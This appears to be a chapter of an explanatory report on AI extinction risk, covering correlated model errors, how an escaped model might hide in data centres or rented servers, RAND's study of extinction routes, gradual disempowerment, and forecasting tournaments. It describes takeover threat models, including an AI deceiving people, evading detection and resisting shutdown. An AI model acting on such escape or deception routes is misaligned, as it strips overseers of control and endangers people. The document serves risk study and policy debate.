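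Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. If the second model is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time. Comparing their answers still catches most errors, but it misses about nine times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

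Flaws are easier to correct in a centrally controlled system once they are found. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, which took about a day. The model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so nobody had to repair millions of computers by hand. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it.

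### When the dangerous system is the distributed one

Criminals have already built software that resists attack in the same way as Baran's grid. GameOver Zeus was a network of up to a million infected computers that stole banking details. The infected machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. In 2014, police and security companies from more than ten countries disrupted it by redirecting its traffic to servers they controlled. A distributed opponent can be beaten, but this took planning and international cooperation, and the software couldn't redesign itself in response.

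Large AI models are much harder to hide than ordinary malware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, while a typical laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory. Such a model can be split among many computers, but then data has to travel between them for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. In 2022 a project called Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model this way on volunteers' machines, at about one token per second. That is too slow for most cyberattacks, though it might be enough for a system that could work slowly.

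For now, a large model that escaped would do best in data centres, many of which belong to a few companies. This concentration, which lets one fault affect so many customers, would also make the model easier to find. But the companies would still have to recognise it among millions of legitimate programs, and its operators could rent servers under false names. A smaller model could hide in far more places, and each improvement in efficiency lets smaller models do more.

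## Scenario studies and forecasts of catastrophe from AI

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would still have to do much more before it could kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2025, examines what else would be involved. Other researchers have asked forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, and can now check how well those forecasters predicted AI's recent progress.

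### RAND's three routes to extinction

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician carried out the RAND study. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to prove it wrong. Only the death of every human being counted, so a collapse did not. They also set aside whether an AI system would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

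The team worked out what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, three dangers often called existential. They gave no probabilities because they doubted that such numbers help policymakers.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a total of just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI system launched them all, there would be too few to hit people everywhere or to irradiate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because that impact is the leading explanation for the loss of more than three-quarters of all species.

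Pathogens were a more serious threat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to that share of the people it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction or rule it out, according to extracts from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

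Isolation probably protects the species more than a large population does. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a town of 20,000 would have two survivors, who might never meet anyone else. An island that closed its harbour in time would still have families, farms and a doctor.

The third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone could not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth too hot to live on. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat, though they could not say what AI would contribute.

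This third route would be very hard to keep secret. Sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, causes more than 20,000 times as much warming over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industry releases roughly 9,000 tonnes of it a year, so 300 million tonnes would equal more than 30,000 years of those emissions. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere noticed that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. An attacker might avoid such detection by storing the gas and releasing it all at once, but would then have to hide the enormous industry making it.

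### What the AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice its plan
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI system would need to be able to run without people because extinction would be slow. Power stations and data centres would soon stop once most of their staff were dead, and the system would still have to hunt down the survivors.

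The four items on this list are not independent. Advances in planning and robotics that let AI run factories would also help it operate without people, so the last three items could arrive within a few years of one another. If each item had a one-in-ten chance, multiplying them to get 1 in 10,000 would therefore understate the chance of all four. Vermeer accepts that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

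An attacker could also combine the three routes. The RAND report notes that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So the study supports the claim that killing everyone is very hard, but it does not establish its authors' original hypothesis that AI cannot do it.

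### The wider research on extinction

In their 2025 review of research on human extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins reach similar conclusions about most of the same dangers. They cite an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, mainly through famine, but another team of modellers expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Either way, the two reviewers think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone. For engineered diseases, one pair of researchers calls the risk "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the next century.

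Unlike RAND, they think an AI system could cause extinction without having that as its objective. In the scenario they link most directly to extinction, developers lose control of a system that can plan better than people can. The system might change the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose, and people would die because it was indifferent to them. Humans have unintentionally wiped out many species in this way.

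RAND's team insisted that extinction would require intent because making enough gas to overheat the planet would take years of concealment, which could hardly happen by accident. That reasoning works while people can still notice and object. A system that had already gained control would not need to hide, and its actions might kill people as a side effect. Whether extinction requires intent therefore depends on whether people lose control first.

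ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins are cautious about all the published probabilities because some dangers are so rare that there is little evidence, others have never happened, and several could interact. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI, but he intends these figures only to be the right order of magnitude. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the question's wording. This difference of 13 percentage points suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

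### An opponent that adapts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues mainly that developers cannot reliably give a very capable AI the goals they intend, and that people would lose a conflict with such a system. They compare humanity facing a far more intelligent AI to a beginner playing chess against a strong program, who cannot predict its moves but can be confident of losing. Their institute's report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the likelihood of extinction on the present course unacceptably high and recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work.

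If they are right, the record of earlier shocks is a poor guide. Unlike a virus, an AI system could study a hospital's emergency plan and attack when the plan was weakest. Checking three known routes to extinction would not help much either, because the system could choose a different one.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, made this objection to RAND a month after the study appeared. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the team had tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, and that an AI system would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That is about one death per 8,000 inhabitants, or about a million deaths in today's world population. Once in control, the system could cause extinction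 by any means and at any speed. It could also pay or deceive people into doing the physical work, so it would not have to wait for good robots.

The example of Rotterdam shows that numbers and dispersal do not protect people from being ruled. However, the Dutch had already been fighting a German invasion for four days when Germany bombed the city, and Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. North Vietnam lost more than a million people in its war with the United States and did not surrender. Germany also lost control of the Netherlands five years after the bombing, when outside armies drove it out, but no outside army could rescue people from an AI system that controlled the whole world.

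One commenter on the Observatory's essay objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should name a strategy that RAND had missed. The commenter also thought the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, not ways of taking power. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can kill it even with simple weapons, as past genocides show.

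The chess comparison also has a weakness, because in chess both sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster who begins with an extra queen should win a slow game against the best program, and people now have a much larger advantage because they own the power stations, chip factories and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, distinguish intelligence from power for this reason. A brilliant AI system can still have little power if people limit what it can access. But programs designed to play without a queen beat many strong amateurs, so an initial advantage does not guarantee a win. People also reduce their own advantage when they let AI systems run more of the economy.

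Defenders could also use other AI systems to find weaknesses in a capable AI that attacks them. Smart relies on this when he expects AIs to keep one another in check. This defence works only if the defenders' systems are reliable and do not share the attacker's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone knows how to ensure this.

The main question is how large the gap in ability between AI and people would be and how quickly it would open. If AI improved over decades, people could learn from a series of failed attacks, but after a sudden leap, the first serious attack might succeed before they had learned anything. Nobody can test the claim that a far more intelligent system would find some way to win, because no such system exists. But researchers can test parts of it, such as whether present systems can hide a long plan from people looking for it.

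### Losing influence without an attack

Even a perfect defence would not help if people gave up control voluntarily. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile system. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want.

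Competition would drive the process. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval, and a government that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. Losses in one area would also make it harder to recover in another. People with little economic power would have less influence over politics, and so less chance of passing laws to restore their economic power.

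Armies show how much institutions depend on consent. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because soldiers refused to storm the parliament. With an automated army, the coup's leaders would not have needed the soldiers' consent.

This process would not refute the optimistic argument's premise about defence, but would make it irrelevant, because there would be no attack to repel. Social complexity could keep growing throughout. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this process would take a lot of research, regulation and international coordination. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the study's co-authors says people could lose all power and die out, quickly or gradually, and thinks this could be more likely than not.

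There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence simply because nobody needed their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive generous pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Norway has remained democratic even though its large oil income makes the government less dependent on taxpayers. People could likewise own shares in AI companies, or vote to tax them.

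Both examples are only partly reassuring. Pensioners have relatives who work, and they once paid taxes themselves. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, whereas many other oil states have remained autocratic. These cases suggest that people keep their influence if they secure it in law and institutions before they lose their economic importance.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair. Millions of people who lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI or sabotage data centres, and customers without wages would buy less from the companies that pay for AI research. This loss of influence could therefore stall long before it became permanent. But resistance might also turn violent,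 which would give governments a reason to rely on automated police.

Progress towards disempowerment is easier to measure than the chance of a sudden takeover. Researchers could track what share of tax revenue comes from human work, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and whether organisations that hand decisions to AI ever take them back. If organisations usually take them back, disempowerment looks much less likely.

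### Forecasts of extinction by 2100

Scenario studies and arguments about mechanisms do not yield a probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, so many people give their own guess, usually called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such guesses are often not comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

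In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast precisely defined events and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for good arguments. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI, and months of discussion barely narrowed it.

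### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not properly understood each other. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

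The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. Both groups read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They did this well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
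|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

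The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%, and the groups moved only slightly closer. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither figure is an average of expert opinion. Final forecasts also varied within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The sceptics' highest forecast was therefore close to the concerned group's lowest.

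Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes any collapse from which people recover. Sceptics thought AI was about eight times more likely to kill over 60% of humanity than to cause an existential catastrophe. But the two groups still gave very different probabilities for that many deaths, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

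The two groups' forecasts were much closer over 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of "severe harm", defined as extinction, a 50% fall in population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Many sceptics evidently expected AI to become dangerous eventually, but centuries later than the concerned group did. If the 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times the sceptics' forecast of an existential catastrophe by then, though severe harm includes milder outcomes.

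The sceptics therefore only partly support the optimistic argument. They agree that human collapse from AI is unlikely this century, but they also see a 30% chance of severe harm, so they are hardly predicting that humanity will cope with AI indefinitely. Several of them told the researchers that even a 1% risk would be much too high.

### Why the two groups started so far apart

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the species that died out after humans arrived. History gives both starting points some support, but neither closely matches AI. The concerned group was also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

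Bayes' rule shows why such different starting points are hard to reconcile. New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a discovery were ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who began at 0.1% would move to about 1%, and someone who began at 25% would move to 77%. To bring a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 200.

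Participants searched for questions that might provide such evidence by 2030. They and the researchers collected about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to come true and what they would then believe about catastrophe. The answers have to be consistent, because a present forecast should equal the average of the possible later ones. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would raise her forecast to 3.37%, its absence must lower it to 0.41%:

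$$0.2\times3.37\%+0.8\times0.41\%\approx1\%.$$

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only about 5%. Sceptics said a real demonstration of these abilities would make them more concerned, while several years without one would reassure the concerned group. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of event sceptics had asked to see, but it doesn't by itself answer this question, which requires all three abilities.

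Questions about progress on ordinary AI tests and early economic effects were of little use for settling the dispute, because both groups already expected AI to become very capable.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

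| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

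The tournament's median superforecaster had expected AI to reach the Olympiad standard in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected \$4.50 and experts \$3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and experts were again further off. Experts tended to expect faster change, rather than simply understanding technology better, and this made their forecasts more accurate than superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

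Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other assuming current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

More recent forecasts of AI test scores have been more accurate, at least over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low, so anyone planning defences against AI attacks would have had less time than the forecasters expected.

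The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Its fifth round, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The question is about AI's abilities, not catastrophe, so the answers don't replace the estimates from 2022 and 2023.

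### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI give some reason to trust their long-term forecasts less. They appear to have assumed that AI would change slowly, and the sceptics' low estimates of catastrophe rest partly on the same assumption. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected the Olympiad result to take 13 years, and it took three. If the sceptics overestimated the time until AI displaces humanity by the same proportion, their date would move from 2450 to about 2120. There's no reason to think the errors are proportional, but a much smaller correction would also move much of their 1,000-year risk into this century.

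On the other hand, the four AI results are not independent. All of them depended on language models improving faster than expected, so a single error by the superforecasters may explain all four misses. Someone who is right about the speed of AI may also be wrong about its goals, or about how well governments would respond. Both groups in the 2023 project expected very capable AI by 2100 but still disagreed enormously about what it would do.

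Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This is a weak test, because the scores were close together and few of the questions concerned AI, but it gives neither side grounds to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

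Forecasting research offers little help over such long periods. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from political questions that are settled within two years. In one large forecasting competition, the average question was open for 214 days. On some slow-moving political questions, experts have beaten simple base rates over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has tested 77-year forecasts, and a correct forecast of extinction could not be scored because no one would be alive to do it.

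The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 does not settle the matter either. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly, it would be about 0.3% a year, and three years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely. On the sceptics' figure, they would be almost certain. These predictions are too similar for the three years to favour either side by more than about 1%, and the concerned group expected most of the danger to come later. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
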